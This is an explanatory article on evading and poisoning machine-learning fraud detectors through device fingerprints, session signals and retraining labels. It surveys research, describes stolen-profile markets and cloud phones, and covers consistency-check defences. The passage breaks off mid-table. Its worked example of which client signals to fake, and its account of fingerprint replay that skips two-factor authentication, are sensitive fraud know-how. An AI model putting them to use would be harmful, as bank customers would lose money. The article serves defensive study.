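# Manipulation of machine-learning fraud detectors through device and session signals and training data

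## How a fraud detector scores a session and learns from it

Fraud detection in banking and online commerce means finding logins and payments that the account's owner did not make, or was deceived into making. Banks, payment firms and online services do much of this with machine-learning models, which learn from past cases and give each new login or payment a risk score, a number for how likely fraud is. The score is based partly on information about the money, such as the amount, the payee and the account's history, and partly on information about the session, the visit during which the login or payment was made. Much of the session information comes from the customer's own phone or computer, and whoever controls that device can change the data it sends.

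*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, requires payment firms to compare transactions with what is typical of the user. At a minimum, they must consider lists of stolen credentials, the transaction amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware in the session. If the firm supplied the access device or software, it must also look for abnormal use. The Council of the EU's (2026) compromise text for a new Payment Services Regulation would also require the payer's firm to monitor a payment before executing it. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament had still to adopt the text as of 19 November.

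### From login to label

Suppose someone logs in to a bank's website one evening and orders a transfer of 900 euros to a payee the account has never paid before. The page loads a script from the bank, which runs in the browser. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on web tracking, explains that such scripts can read data through the browser's functions, store data in the browser, and send what they collect to a server in a web address, in the body or header of a request, or in a cookie. On the bank's own pages, its script can do the same to assemble a device fingerprint, the set of hardware, software and browser attributes by which a service recognises a device. It can also collect behavioural telemetry, a record of how the user types, taps, swipes, moves the pointer or navigates. The server logs session signals, which are data about this one visit: the network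 address, the cookies, the timing of requests and the pages opened.

Software then turns these records into features, the numbers and yes/no values that a model takes as input. One feature might be whether this fingerprint has appeared on the account before, and another might be how 900 euros compares with the customer's usual transfer. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, stress that fraud detectors usually use features that combine many transactions. The same transfer therefore gives different values on different accounts.

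Some systems score the payment and the session separately. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) describes a design with a transaction stream, which covers purchases, transfers and withdrawals, and a session stream, which covers logins, identity checks and newly added payees. Each stream has its own risk score because different frauds leave traces in different data. After an account takeover, when someone else uses a genuine customer's account, the amounts may look normal. The only sign of a hijacked session may be that it appears in two cities or on two devices.

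*ARMS* (2020) describes a common arrangement in which a model trained offline on historical data gives a transaction a fraud score, a probability between 0 and 1, and a set of rules then accepts the transaction, raises an alert or declines it. The rules can use both the score and individual features. Several may fire at once with contradictory results, so they need an order of priority. Banks and online services often use risk-based authentication as an option between approval and refusal, asking for extra proof of identity only when a login looks risky. *Session Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends the idea past the login: a service that detects potential fraud during a session should make the user authenticate again, end the session or notify staff.

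How a bank handles an alert determines what the detector can learn. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes this process in retail banking. The customer receives a message asking about the payment, and if the customer doesn't answer, the alert goes to a specialist. When the specialists have no time, the bank drops the alert or puts it in a backlog. The bank eventually labels the session fraudulent or legitimate. An investigator may confirm the fraud, or the customer may complain. If neither happens, the bank counts the payment as legitimate. Labels can take weeks to become reliable, and if the bank blocked a payment outright, it may never find out who was behind it.

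Banks retrain on these labels because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods both change. The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combined two classifiers, one trained on recent alerts that investigators had answered and the other on labels that arrived later. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much each contributed. Investigators look mainly at what the detector flags, so its output partly determines the data it is later trained on. In *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues treat this feedback as a danger in itself, because reusing outputs as later inputs can turn a small error into a lasting one.

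### Who controls each signal

*AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposal for judging the risk of a login, lists many features, which come from three sources. Most come from the client, meaning the user's browser or app. These include the browser and operating system versions, the screen resolution, the installed fonts, the device's clock, touch data, and whether the user typed or pasted the password. They also include a canvas fingerprint, a short code computed from an image that the browser draws slightly differently depending on hardware and software. The server can observe other features directly, such as several accounts logging in from one network address within a short time. The rest come from the service's records of how many successful logins came from the device, when the device first appeared, and at what hour the customer usually logs in.

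Client-reported signals are easy to falsify because the bank's script runs on a machine the bank does not control. For example, the script reads the screen size from the browser. An anti-detect browser, which is built to present a chosen or altered fingerprint, can return a false size, and the script may have no independent way to measure the screen. A fraudster can also alter the message the script sends, or replay a signal recorded from a genuine device or session. Encryption does not prevent this, because it protects the message from outsiders on the network and the fraudster controls one end of the connection. The server may be unable to tell a false message from a genuine one unless the device can add attestation, a signed statement about itself or its software that the server can verify.

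Signals that the server observes are harder, but not impossible, to fake. A fraudster can route traffic through a connection in the victim's city, but needs access to a real one because the server sends its replies there. Account history is even harder to change because doing so requires real activity on the account.

Although the bank stores the count of past logins from a device in its own database, it looks up that count using a fingerprint that the client reports. A fraudster who copies the fingerprint of a customer's device therefore also benefits from the customer's good record. Session cookies have a similar weakness. The server creates the secret in the cookie and can recognise a forgery, but anyone who steals an ordinary cookie can use it.

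Detectors still use client-reported signals because not every fraudster hides them well. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case of credit-card fraud in which the risk team responded with emergency rules on payment behaviour, setting thresholds for the number of top-ups, the share that failed and the amounts. The best weak signal in backtesting was an old, general-purpose one for device spoofing that had no direct connection with card payments. It covered jailbroken phones, emulators (software that imitates a phone) and devices shared by several accounts.

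### A worked score

An invented detector makes the arithmetic visible. It has four yes/no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if not:

- *d*: the device is new to the account (client-reported)
- *n*: the network address does not match the customer's usual location (server-observed)
- *t*: the typing looks machine-like (client-reported)
- *p*: the payee is new (account history)

A logistic model adds up the weights of the features that are present, starting from a negative number called the intercept, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

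$$z = -4 + 2.5d + 1.5n + 1.5t + 1.0p, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In this example, the bank approves any session that scores below 0.30, challenges those from 0.30 to 0.80, and blocks those above 0.80. These thresholds are invented, like the weights, although *Trackly* (2026), a platform that scores user behaviour with rules, also sets its low-risk threshold at 0.3. Now suppose the person sending the 900 euros is a fraudster with a stolen password, using an unfamiliar computer and automated typing.

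| What the fraudster hides | Sum *z* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0.92 | Block |
| New device | 0 | 0.50 | Challenge |
| New device and machine-like typing | −1.5 | 0.18 | Approve |
| Machine-like typing and network mismatch | −0.5 | 0.38 | Challenge |

The fraudster gets through by changing two client-reported signals. The network address still looks wrong and the payee is still new, but together they add only 2.5, which leaves the sum below the roughly −0.85 needed to reach the threshold. The last row shows that while the device still counts as new and the money is going to a new payee, the score stays at 0.38 or higher, whatever the fraudster does about typing and network.

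If the bank lowered its threshold to catch the session that scores 0.18, it would also challenge every customer with a new phone. An honest customer who has just bought a phone, with nothing else unusual, has the same sum of −1.5 and therefore the same score.

### Evasion and poisoning

The fraudster in the table used evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained detector misses a fraud, without changing the detector itself. Poisoning means influencing the training data so that the detector makes errors the attacker wants after it is retrained.

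Evading the detector can corrupt its training data, which can make later evasion easier. Suppose the bank approves many sessions like the one that scored 0.18, in which only the network mismatch and the new payee are visible, and labels them legitimate before any complaints arrive. The training data now include many apparently honest customers on unfamiliar networks, and retraining might cut the weight of the network mismatch from 1.5 to 0.5. A fraudster who hides only the new device would then score 0.27 instead of 0.50, and would no longer need to disguise the automated typing.

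Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payment company Worldline, doubted in 2023 that anyone could do this to a large bank. They argued that fraudsters generally cannot reach the training set, and that even a large group would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number that a production system handles each day. But they also noted that a system that retrains to keep up with changing habits can give the most recent data a disproportionate influence, in which case the attacker needs fewer transactions.

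NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2, 2025) places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage, and lists six capabilities that an attacker may have. A fraudster outside the bank clearly has two. They control the testing data, meaning the inputs that a deployed model receives, because they control the device. Each attempted login or payment also gives them a weak form of query access, the ability to submit inputs and see predictions. They can control training data only indirectly, through sessions that the bank later learns from. Even then, the bank assigns the labels. NIST lists this restriction as "label limit", and an attack that works within it is clean-label poisoning. Controlling the model's parameters or source code would normally require an insider or a compromised supplier.

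Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture, and researchers study this case mostly to find out how much damage an attack could do. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and NIST notes that in finance it matters whether they know the feature representation, since software computes the features before passing them to the model. Fraudsters can learn part of this representation by watching what the collecting script reads on their own machines, but the weights, thresholds and account-history features stay on the bank's servers.

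*FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which proposes an attack on card-fraud detectors, formalizes this uneven position by splitting a transaction's features into those the attacker controls, such as the amount, those the attacker knows, such as the card number, and those the attacker cannot see. The detector outputs a single 0 or 1 that indicates whether to block the transaction.

An attacker who sees only decisions has to find the boundary by trial and error, which is harder than making changes that lower a visible score. According to NIST, recent methods can do this with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. That could be a great many against a bank, even if it may be few against an image classifier. Lunghi and colleagues point out that each attempt with a payment card needs a stolen or cloned card, and automatic checks limit how often a fraudster can use it. An approved payment is also weak evidence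 of success, because an investigator may still block the card later. To make fewer attempts, the attacker can build a surrogate model that imitates the detector, work out the changes on it, and then try them on the bank.

Real attackers may not need optimisation methods to evade a detector. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation methods, which takes about as much sophistication as hiding a new device.

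### Precision, recall and rare fraud

Tests of fraud detectors commonly use three measures. Recall is the share of fraudulent sessions that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are fraudulent. Precision depends heavily on how common fraud is, so many published results look better than they would in a bank, where fraud is rarer.

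Take a million payments of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a rate of 0.1%, again an invented figure. A detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 1% flags 800 frauds. It also flags 9,990 legitimate payments, because 1% of 999,000 is a large number. Its precision is 800 out of 10,790, or about 7%. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and fraud rate *π*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

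On a test set in which half the cases are fraud, the same detector would have a precision of nearly 99%, only because fraud makes up a larger share of the cases. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative, since a program that approved all of the million payments would be 99.9% accurate.

The fraud rate also affects how to read a score. The invented detector gives 0.018 to a session with no warning signs, eighteen times the fraud rate in this example. A model trained on a sample enriched with frauds tends to produce such inflated scores. A bank can still use them to rank sessions from less to more suspicious, but it would greatly overestimate the risk if it read 0.18 as an 18% chance of fraud.

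Investigators also have limited time. The 2018 card-fraud system raised a small, fixed number of alerts each day, so its practical value depended on how many frauds ranked near the top. In such a system, suspicious activity can escape an alert if enough other cases that day rank higher.

Successful evasion can also be hard to see in the total number of alerts. If fraudsters learn to hide their devices and recall falls from 80% to 60%, the detector in the example flags 600 frauds instead of 800. Alerts drop from 10,790 to 10,590, a decrease of less than 2% that a bank could easily mistake for a quiet week. The bank now approves the 200 frauds it no longer flags, and will record them as legitimate unless a customer complains.

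## Copied and altered device fingerprints

Another machine can send the same fingerprint values as a customer's device, so a match does not prove that the customer's device is connecting. Fraudsters exploit this to get into existing accounts, to hide that thousands of login attempts come from one machine, and to open new accounts for later use.

### What a fingerprint contains

A script can read the basic attributes of a browser fingerprint directly, including the browser and operating system versions, language, time zone, screen size and list of plugins. Other attributes come from small tests. To find out which fonts a computer has, a page displays the same text in many fonts and measures each copy. Text in a missing font appears in a default font and has that font's dimensions. Canvas fingerprinting is another such test, and audio fingerprinting works in much the same way, but with a short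 computed sound instead of an image.

Some attributes distinguish devices much better than others. *Him of Many Faces* (2023), by Wu, Sun and colleagues, examined traffic to 14 commercial websites from January to June 2021. It found about 26 million different canvas results but only 82,000 descriptions of graphics hardware. Together, the recorded attributes formed 1.67 billion distinct fingerprints. A March 2026 report on phone-based fraud by the security company Group-IB lists further attributes, including the processor model and identifiers for the handset or its Android installation.

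Browsers provide most of this information for ordinary reasons. A page uses the screen size to arrange its contents and the canvas function to draw charts and games. Any site can request the same attributes, generally without asking the user's permission. Cookies are better protected because a browser normally returns a cookie only to the site that set it. A phishing page that imitates a bank therefore cannot read the bank's cookie, but it can collect much of the fingerprint that the bank would collect.

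Honest customers' fingerprints also change. In Wu and colleagues' data, the median number of fingerprints per genuine account rose from about one to more than 1.5 over six months, as people updated their browsers and logged in from other devices. A bank that demanded extra proof after every small change would constantly interrupt its customers, but if it tolerates some changes, it may also accept an imperfect copy of a customer's fingerprint.

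### What the fraudster wants to look like

To take over an existing account, a fraudster wants to make their device look like the victim's. This requires a copy of the victim's device fingerprint and usually the victim's password.

Someone who tries thousands of stolen passwords wants to look like many unrelated devices, because a site may block any fingerprint that appears in too many requests. It may not matter whether those devices exist, as long as they seem different.

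When a fraudster opens a new account, the bank has no earlier device to compare with. The fraudster wants to look like an ordinary new customer, with a plausible device that has no obvious link to other recent applicants.

An anti-detect browser can serve all of these purposes. It stores sets of attributes as profiles, so its user can load a profile stolen from a victim or keep a separate invented one for every account. An altered fingerprint does not prove fraud, since some privacy browsers change attributes to stop advertisers from tracking people. Sites can sometimes recognise an invented profile because its attributes contradict one another, but a careful copy of a real device contains fewer contradictions.

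### Getting past extra authentication

With risk-based authentication, a suspicious login often triggers two-factor authentication, such as a request for a code sent to a phone. In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested whether a copied device fingerprint could make a service skip this step. They cite a study of more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, in which a second factor tied to a device blocked over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing.

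In their scenario, the victim enters a password on a phishing page, which also collects the browser's fingerprint in the same way as the real service. The attacker then logs in from another computer that reports the victim's fingerprint. This works only if the victim opens the phishing page on a device the service already knows. Someone with only a password from an old data breach cannot use the method, because the breach does not include the fingerprint.

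The researchers tested by hand 300 popular websites that supported two-factor authentication and ran fingerprinting code. They used test accounts or their own accounts, with a Mac laptop as the victim's device and a Windows laptop as the attacker's. They checked that a site remembered the Mac and challenged the Windows laptop. Then they deleted the Mac's cookies and other stored data. If the site still remembered the Mac, it was probably using the fingerprint.

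Only 16 of the 300 services used fingerprints to recognise devices, while the others relied on cookies. The 16 included two of the four banks tested and four of the eight tax-preparation services. The copied fingerprint worked at 10 of the 16. Nine of these let the attacker's computer log in without a second factor. The tenth, an ad-blocking service that normally emails its users about logins from new devices, sent no email.

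What separated the 10 from the other six was how each service treated the network address.

| Rule for the network address | Services | Copied fingerprint worked |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 5 |
| Address must be in the user's city | 2 | 2 |
| Address must match, but the service trusts one stated in the request | 3 | 3 |
| Connection must come from an address used before | 6 | 0 |

An attacker can easily rent a connection in the victim's city. Three services with stricter rules relied on the origin stated in the request, which the attacker can set freely. The last six services checked the connection itself. A phishing page can learn the victim's network address, but the attacker cannot use it without access to the victim's connection, which malware on the victim's computer could provide. The rule would also require honest customers to supply a second factor when their addresses change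 because they travel or switch networks.

Lin and colleagues also removed copied attributes one at a time to see which ones each service checked. Of the 14 services that used a second factor, eight relied on basic attributes alone, and two of those checked only the line of text that describes the browser and operating system. The other six also used canvas images, fonts or similar tests. A service can make canvas results specific to its site by having the browser draw a custom picture, but three of the tax services used the default picture from the same public software library. An attacker who collected the result once could use it at all three.

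The 10 successes are a large share of the services that relied on fingerprints, but a small share of the 300. The researchers retested the affected services at least 20 times between April and September 2021, and some of the services changed their defenses during that time. One trading service began to turn on two-factor authentication by default for new accounts, but left existing ones unchanged. A tax service replaced fingerprints with cookies. A web-infrastructure company's address check had blocked an attacker with stolen cookies and a copied fingerprint in the first tests, but the company later removed its checks, and stolen cookies then worked from any device. By publication, six companies had replied to the researchers' warnings, including a bank that confirmed the attack and was working on a fix.

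The researchers advised services to combine fingerprints with stricter address checks and to ask for a second factor whenever an expected cookie is missing. They also wanted services to let customers require a second factor at every login, and preferably to make that the default. Such measures inconvenience users. When the researchers used Brave, a browser that randomises canvas results for privacy, the services that used canvas fingerprints for authentication asked for a second factor every time.

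### What phishing pages collect

Between December 2020 and August 2022, Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues examined 1.7 million active phishing pages to find out whether real phishers collect fingerprint data (*Rods with Laser Beams*, 2023). Their software opened each page as soon as a security company detected it and logged any use of 109 browser functions that can contribute to a fingerprint. Overall, 18.7% of the pages used at least one of these functions, and the monthly share rose from about 12% to 26.6%.

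A phishing page can also examine a visitor's browser to detect a security company's automated crawler and show it harmless content, which is called cloaking. About a third of the fingerprinting pages used the data only to adapt their content or redirect the visitor. The rest, about one in eight of all the phishing pages, sent the data to a server or stored it in a cookie. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues could not tell whether these phishers wanted to imitate the victim's device or just track visitors.

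They came closer to an answer by comparing each phishing page with the login page it imitated, leaving out real sites that used only a handful of fingerprinting functions. Of the 218,611 phishing pages in this comparison, 20% used every fingerprinting function that the real login page used. Not all of them could necessarily produce a working copy of a fingerprint. Lin and colleagues had found six phishing pages that imitated a ride-sharing service and collected all the right attributes, but drew the wrong picture or tested the wrong fonts, so the results would not have matched. On the other hand, the crawler did not fill in forms, so it may have missed fingerprinting that began only after a victim entered a password.

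A sophisticated script is not good evidence of login fraud either. One campaign impersonated 15 companies and used 31 fingerprinting functions on each page. Researchers who read its disguised code by hand found that it used most of these functions for cloaking.

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence that phishers collected what a particular bank checked, because they knew which attributes one of the vulnerable banks required. From May 2020 to April 2021, 74 of the 330 phishing pages aimed at that bank (22%) collected all of those attributes, compared with 8% over the whole period from 2018. The researchers suggest that phishers were adapting to the bank's defences. But the bank used only basic attributes, so some of the increase could reflect the general spread of fingerprinting scripts.

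### The trade in stolen profiles

A phishing page collects the victim's browser fingerprint once, and that fingerprint can go out of date. Malware on the victim's computer can keep sending updates, and it can also steal cookies and passwords for many services. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes how criminals sold such data through an invite-only Russian market with profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. Each profile combined passwords, cookies and fingerprints, and the seller supplied a browser extension that reproduced the victim's browser on the buyer's computer. If the victim changed a password or updated some software, the malware could update the profile.

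The profiles were meant to defeat risk-based authentication, and there is some evidence that such information helps attackers. Campobasso and Allodi cite earlier research in which attacks using profile data from phishing kits were 40 times more likely to succeed than attacks using leaked passwords. The fingerprint may not explain all of that difference, because a freshly phished password is also more likely to work than one from an old leak.

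In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) measured sales on a leading market of this kind. The market sold each profile once and then removed it from the listings, so they could count sales by tracking which profiles disappeared permanently. They estimated that the market sold up to about 700 profiles a day and took in $540,000 to $715,000 over 161 days. Buyers especially wanted North American profiles and those with access to cryptocurrency services. A profile's chance of selling fell sharply after the first day and was negligible after the sixth, which suggests that buyers valued recent data.

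Genesis Market, which opened in March 2018, sold similar packages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers, including over 80 million sets of login details. Customers could search by location and by type of account, such as banking or email. They used the passwords, cookies and fingerprints together to impersonate the account's owner on a website. Fortune (2023) reported that law enforcement agencies in 17 countries disrupted the market in April 2023. Krebs on Security reported 119 arrests.

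The packages make it hard to judge how much the fingerprints contributed. A valid cookie can let its holder into an account without a new login, and the site may then never compare fingerprints. At other sites, a buyer might need the fingerprint to use the stolen cookie or password. Criminals who control the victim's computer may not need a copied fingerprint, since they can sometimes act from the original device.

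### Many devices from one machine

Wu and colleagues compared fraudulent and ordinary traffic on the same websites. Their data covered 36 billion requests to banks, shops, airlines and other businesses that used a detection system from the security company F5. The system classified 42.5% of the requests as coming from bots or fraudsters. The researchers called the fingerprints in these requests adversarial and the rest benign.

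Of all distinct fingerprints, 90.3% appeared only in benign traffic, 8.1% only in adversarial traffic, and 1.6% in both. The overlap varied widely by industry. At the banks, about three quarters of the fingerprints in adversarial traffic also appeared in benign traffic, compared with fewer than 4% at the airlines, where automated copying of prices was common. A blocklist of fingerprints seen only in attacks would therefore miss most of those used against the banks, and blocking the shared fingerprints could affect real customers.

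Simple scripts that imitated benign traffic accounted for 78% of adversarial requests but only 7% of adversarial fingerprints, because they reused the same few fingerprints so often. These scripts generally copied the description of a real browser and left out everything that a page would have to measure. Such gaps are easy to see, since 86% of adversarial fingerprints had no description of the graphics hardware, compared with 1.4% of benign ones.

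Attackers chose more realistic tools when each success was worth more. Scripts made 93% of the requests that copied website content, but only 30% of those involved in fraudulent transactions. For fraud, attackers mostly used automated or modified browsers, which can supply all the expected attributes. Each day, about half the fingerprints used by one fraudster tracked for a month were new and half were old, apparently to avoid using any one too often.

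Attackers testing stolen passwords nearly always used a separate fingerprint for each account they tried to enter. But at one bank, accounts that had been taken over had an average of 7.2 fingerprints each, compared with 1.3 for accounts in normal use. Wu and colleagues suggest that several criminals were using the same accounts, possibly after buying them from one another. A sudden series of new devices can therefore warn a bank that someone else has gained control of an account.

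All of these comparisons depend on F5's classification. Any fraudster who copied a customer's device well enough to deceive the system would appear in the benign group, so the study probably underestimates how much the two groups overlap. According to the study, which F5 employees co-wrote, people reviewed uncertain cases and the websites reported mistakes. These checks could correct only the errors that someone noticed.

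### New accounts and rented phones

Fraudsters also need accounts of their own, for example to receive stolen money. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, describes how a Russian-speaking criminal automated opening them. The attacker set up anti-detect browser profiles and routed traffic through home internet connections. Bots then opened accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, using automated tools to solve CAPTCHAs, read confirmation emails and complete identity checks. The attacker kept the verified accounts for later use.

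The same attacker also had real people pass identity checks. Victims visited a lookalike website that relayed their information to the genuine verification service. While they completed the real check, the attacker captured their documents and the verified session, then continued the session from another machine. Anthropic does not say how many accounts were created or which parts of the sign-up process Claude carried out, so the case shows that criminals combine these methods but not how often they succeed.

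A fraudster can also give a new account its own device. Group-IB describes how criminals use cloud phones, which are Android devices in a data centre that a user rents and controls over the internet. Fraudsters previously used emulators, but these often show a desktop processor or lack the sensors of a real phone. According to Group-IB, major platforms detect common emulators about 95% of the time or more. Cloud phones run on the same type of processor as ordinary phones and can have plausible hardware identifiers and mobile network addresses. Renting one can cost as little as 10 to 50 US cents an hour.

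The fraudster opens a bank account on a cloud phone, or tricks someone else into completing the identity check on it. Some account holders knowingly sell their accounts without being told what the buyer will do with them. Criminals then offer the account for sale with continued access to the phone. Group-IB found accounts at two digital payment firms advertised for $50 to $200 each. Some were "pre-warmed", meaning the account already had a harmless history on that device.

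Selling access to a cloud phone along with the bank account opened on it removes the warning sign that Wu and colleagues saw in compromised accounts. Suppose a bank links an account to the phone on which the customer opened it, and asks for extra proof when someone tries to make a transfer from another phone. If criminals sell only the account, the buyer has to log in from a new device. If they also sell access to the cloud phone, the buyer can connect to the data centre and use the original device remotely. The phone still has the same identifiers, banking app and history with the bank. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Phones Linked to Rising Financial Fraud Threat* points out, the bank may see a familiar device even though someone else now controls it.

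The fingerprint in this case may be accurate. Checking it more thoroughly would only confirm that the account is on the same phone as before, but the bank needs to know whether the same person is using it. Group-IB says the behavioural patterns will also appear unchanged, but this seems less certain because the buyer may type or navigate differently from the seller. Group-IB itself advises banks to compare behaviour across sessions.

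How cloud phones are used can also help identify them. Group-IB found that many lacked the usual range of apps but had several banking apps or tools for hiding the network address. Some always reported a full battery or never moved while someone was supposedly holding them. The company says daily unique logins fell drastically among its customers in Central Asia after it combined such signs in a new detection rule. It does not publish the size of the fall or the number of honest customers affected, so this is weak evidence of the rule's accuracy.

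### What the losses can be traced to

To attribute a loss to fingerprint manipulation, an investigator would need to know that the bank would have stopped or challenged the session without it. None of these sources establishes this for money stolen from real customers. Lin and colleagues came closest to showing cause and effect by comparing logins with and without a copied fingerprint, but they used test accounts or their own and stole nothing. The studies of phishing pages and website traffic counted pages and requests but reported no loss amounts.

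Campobasso and Allodi estimated that criminals paid the market $540,000 to $715,000 for stolen profiles. The victims may have lost much more, or nothing if a buyer failed to get into their accounts. For Genesis Market, the U.S. Department of Justice reported the numbers of computers and login details but did not estimate the losses due to fingerprints. Because the market sold fingerprints with passwords and cookies, even a reliable total of its victims' losses would not show how much each contributed.

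The largest figure is in the report on cloud phones, which Group-IB links to £485.2 million of losses in the United Kingdom. This is the total for all authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, so it includes cases that involved no cloud phone. The victim usually pays from a genuine device, though a cloud phone could help the criminal run the account that receives the money. Group-IB dates the losses to 2023 and Infosecurity Magazine dates them to 2022. The earlier year is more likely because the figure comes from an annual report dated 2023.

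Group-IB's only estimate specific to cloud phones is an accumulated loss of $150,000 in Uzbekistan. It based this on the number of active cloud phones its own product detected, rather than a total of confirmed thefts. The estimate could be too low if the product missed many phones, or too high if some of the phones it detected had nothing to do with fraud.

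## Checking device signals against one another

Fraudsters who alter a device fingerprint often leave parts that don't fit the rest. iPhones have touchscreens and come in only about a dozen screen resolutions, so a session that reports an iPhone with no touch support, or with a desktop monitor's resolution, probably did not come from an iPhone. A consistency check looks for contradictions like these and can work even on a new account.

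Real devices have few of the possible combinations of fingerprint attributes, because manufacturers sell a limited range of models and each version of a browser behaves in much the same way on all of them. To match a real device, someone who changes one attribute has to change every other attribute that depends on it, including some whose connection is hard to foresee.

A fingerprint copied whole from a victim's device may contain no contradictions. To detect it, the bank has to compare it with something the fraudster did not copy, such as how the browser opens an encrypted connection or carries out a new task.

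A detector can use a contradiction between device signals as another feature in its risk score. Suppose the invented detector described earlier gives this feature a weight of 1.5. The fraudster who hid the new device and the machine-like typing scored 0.18, and the bank approved the transfer. If signals in the altered fingerprint contradict one another, the sum rises from −1.5 to 0 and the score rises to 0.50, so the bank asks for more proof of identity.

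### Contradictions within a request and over time

One set of rules for finding contradictions is FP-Inconsistent, which *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) covers in its review of earlier research. Its developers set up a website to attract bots and paid 20 bot services to visit it. The site received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023. Two detectors examined these requests; DataDome missed 44.56% and BotD missed 52.93%. The study's abstract swaps these two rates, but its results for the individual services fit the order given here.

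The services sold fake website visits, which are useful for advertising fraud, and none of the visits were attempts to get into a bank account. Wu and colleagues found that attackers used more realistic tools when a successful attack was worth more, so the same rules might catch a smaller share of bank fraud.

Many of the bots had altered their fingerprints carelessly. Requests that supposedly came from iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones had only 12. Of the ten reported iPhone resolutions most likely to get past DataDome, nine matched no real iPhone. Location signals sometimes conflicted too. One service promised visits from Europe. The network addresses of 99.83% of its requests were in a suitable time zone, but only 56% of the browsers reported such a time zone.

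To turn these observations into rules, the developers sorted the attributes into screen, device, browser and location groups and compared pairs within each group. They counted how many different values of one attribute appeared with each value of the other. For example, a real iPhone can register five touches at once, but the supposed iPhones in the data reported several other numbers. The developers started with the values that appeared with the most different values and picked out the impossible combinations. They wrote a rule for each one, such as a rule that no iPad has 32 processor cores.

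Other rules compare requests made at different times. A computer does not normally gain processor cores between visits, though its location and browser version may change. The developers stored a random number in a cookie on each visiting device, so later requests with the same number should come from the same device. FP-Inconsistent flags a request if the cookie is the same but the number of cores or the amount of memory has changed. It also flags a request if its time zone differs from all those already seen from the same network address.

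| Rules added to the detector | Missed by DataDome | Missed by BotD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.56% | 52.93% |
| Contradictions within a request | 23.96% | 29.67% |
| Contradictions over time | 43.47% | 51.91% |
| Both | 23.12% | 29.14% |

Together, the rules cut the number of missed requests by 48.11% for DataDome and 44.95% for BotD. Almost all of the improvement came from checking for contradictions within a single request rather than over time. A bot can also avoid the checks over time that use cookies by deleting its cookies. Results varied among the services, and one small service still got more than 92% of its requests past each detector with all the rules in place.

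When the developers derived the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest, detection was less than half a percentage point worse. But both sets of requests came from the same 20 services, so the test doesn't measure how well the rules would work against a new service.

The developers also gave students at their university a separate link to the site. The rules correctly left 96.84% of the resulting 2,206 requests unflagged (the true negative rate) and wrongly flagged about 70. Some of the students may have been experimenting with tools that alter the browser's description. A bank that blocked every flagged session would find this error rate hard to accept. In the earlier example of a million payments with 1,000 frauds, a false positive rate of 3.16% would mean about 31,600 false alarms.

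### Comparing the browser with its connection

The server can collect some evidence without running a script on the page. Before a browser loads a secure page, it and the server agree on how to encrypt the connection, using a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The browser starts by sending a Client Hello message, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. A widely used tool called JA4 condenses this message into a short code, which *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) combines with browser fingerprints to recognise AI agents that browse the web.

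A bank can check whether a connection matches its user-agent string, the text that gives the browser's name, version and operating system. According to *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026), browsers have stable preferences for encryption methods and list optional features in a characteristic order, while automated programs often offer outdated methods or use an unusual order. The study also treats a missing language preference as a strong sign of automation, because browsers normally send one with each request.

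A simple script that copies Chrome's user-agent string may fail this comparison, but an anti-detect browser built from Chrome's own code can pass it because it opens the connection as Chrome does. The server observes the Client Hello directly, but the client writes it, so a capable attacker can imitate another browser's message.

In practice, many websites seem to block bots on simpler evidence. Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser configurations. Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, was blocked on 15% of the sites when it ran without a visible window, compared with 7% for the other configurations. The researchers then altered the headers, the short lines of information a browser sends with each request, and concluded that headers alone caused 75% of the blocks that only the windowless browser had met. Yet 46% of the sites ran scripts that checked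 for properties found only in automated browsers. Some sites may collect this evidence without using it, or may use it only at login.

### Browser Polygraph

In *Browser Polygraph* (2024), Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues tested a consistency check of the same name with a large, unnamed financial company. The company required a response within 100 milliseconds and less than one kilobyte of data per user. Three existing fingerprinting tools collected between 10 and 60 kilobytes, and one of them took about 1.5 seconds. Browser Polygraph collected about one kilobyte and took six milliseconds on average.

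The researchers examined several anti-detect browsers, which they call fraud browsers, and found three categories based on how the browsers present a false identity. They added a fourth category for ordinary browsers that criminals load with stolen data.

| What the fraudster uses | Can Browser Polygraph detect it? |
|---|---|
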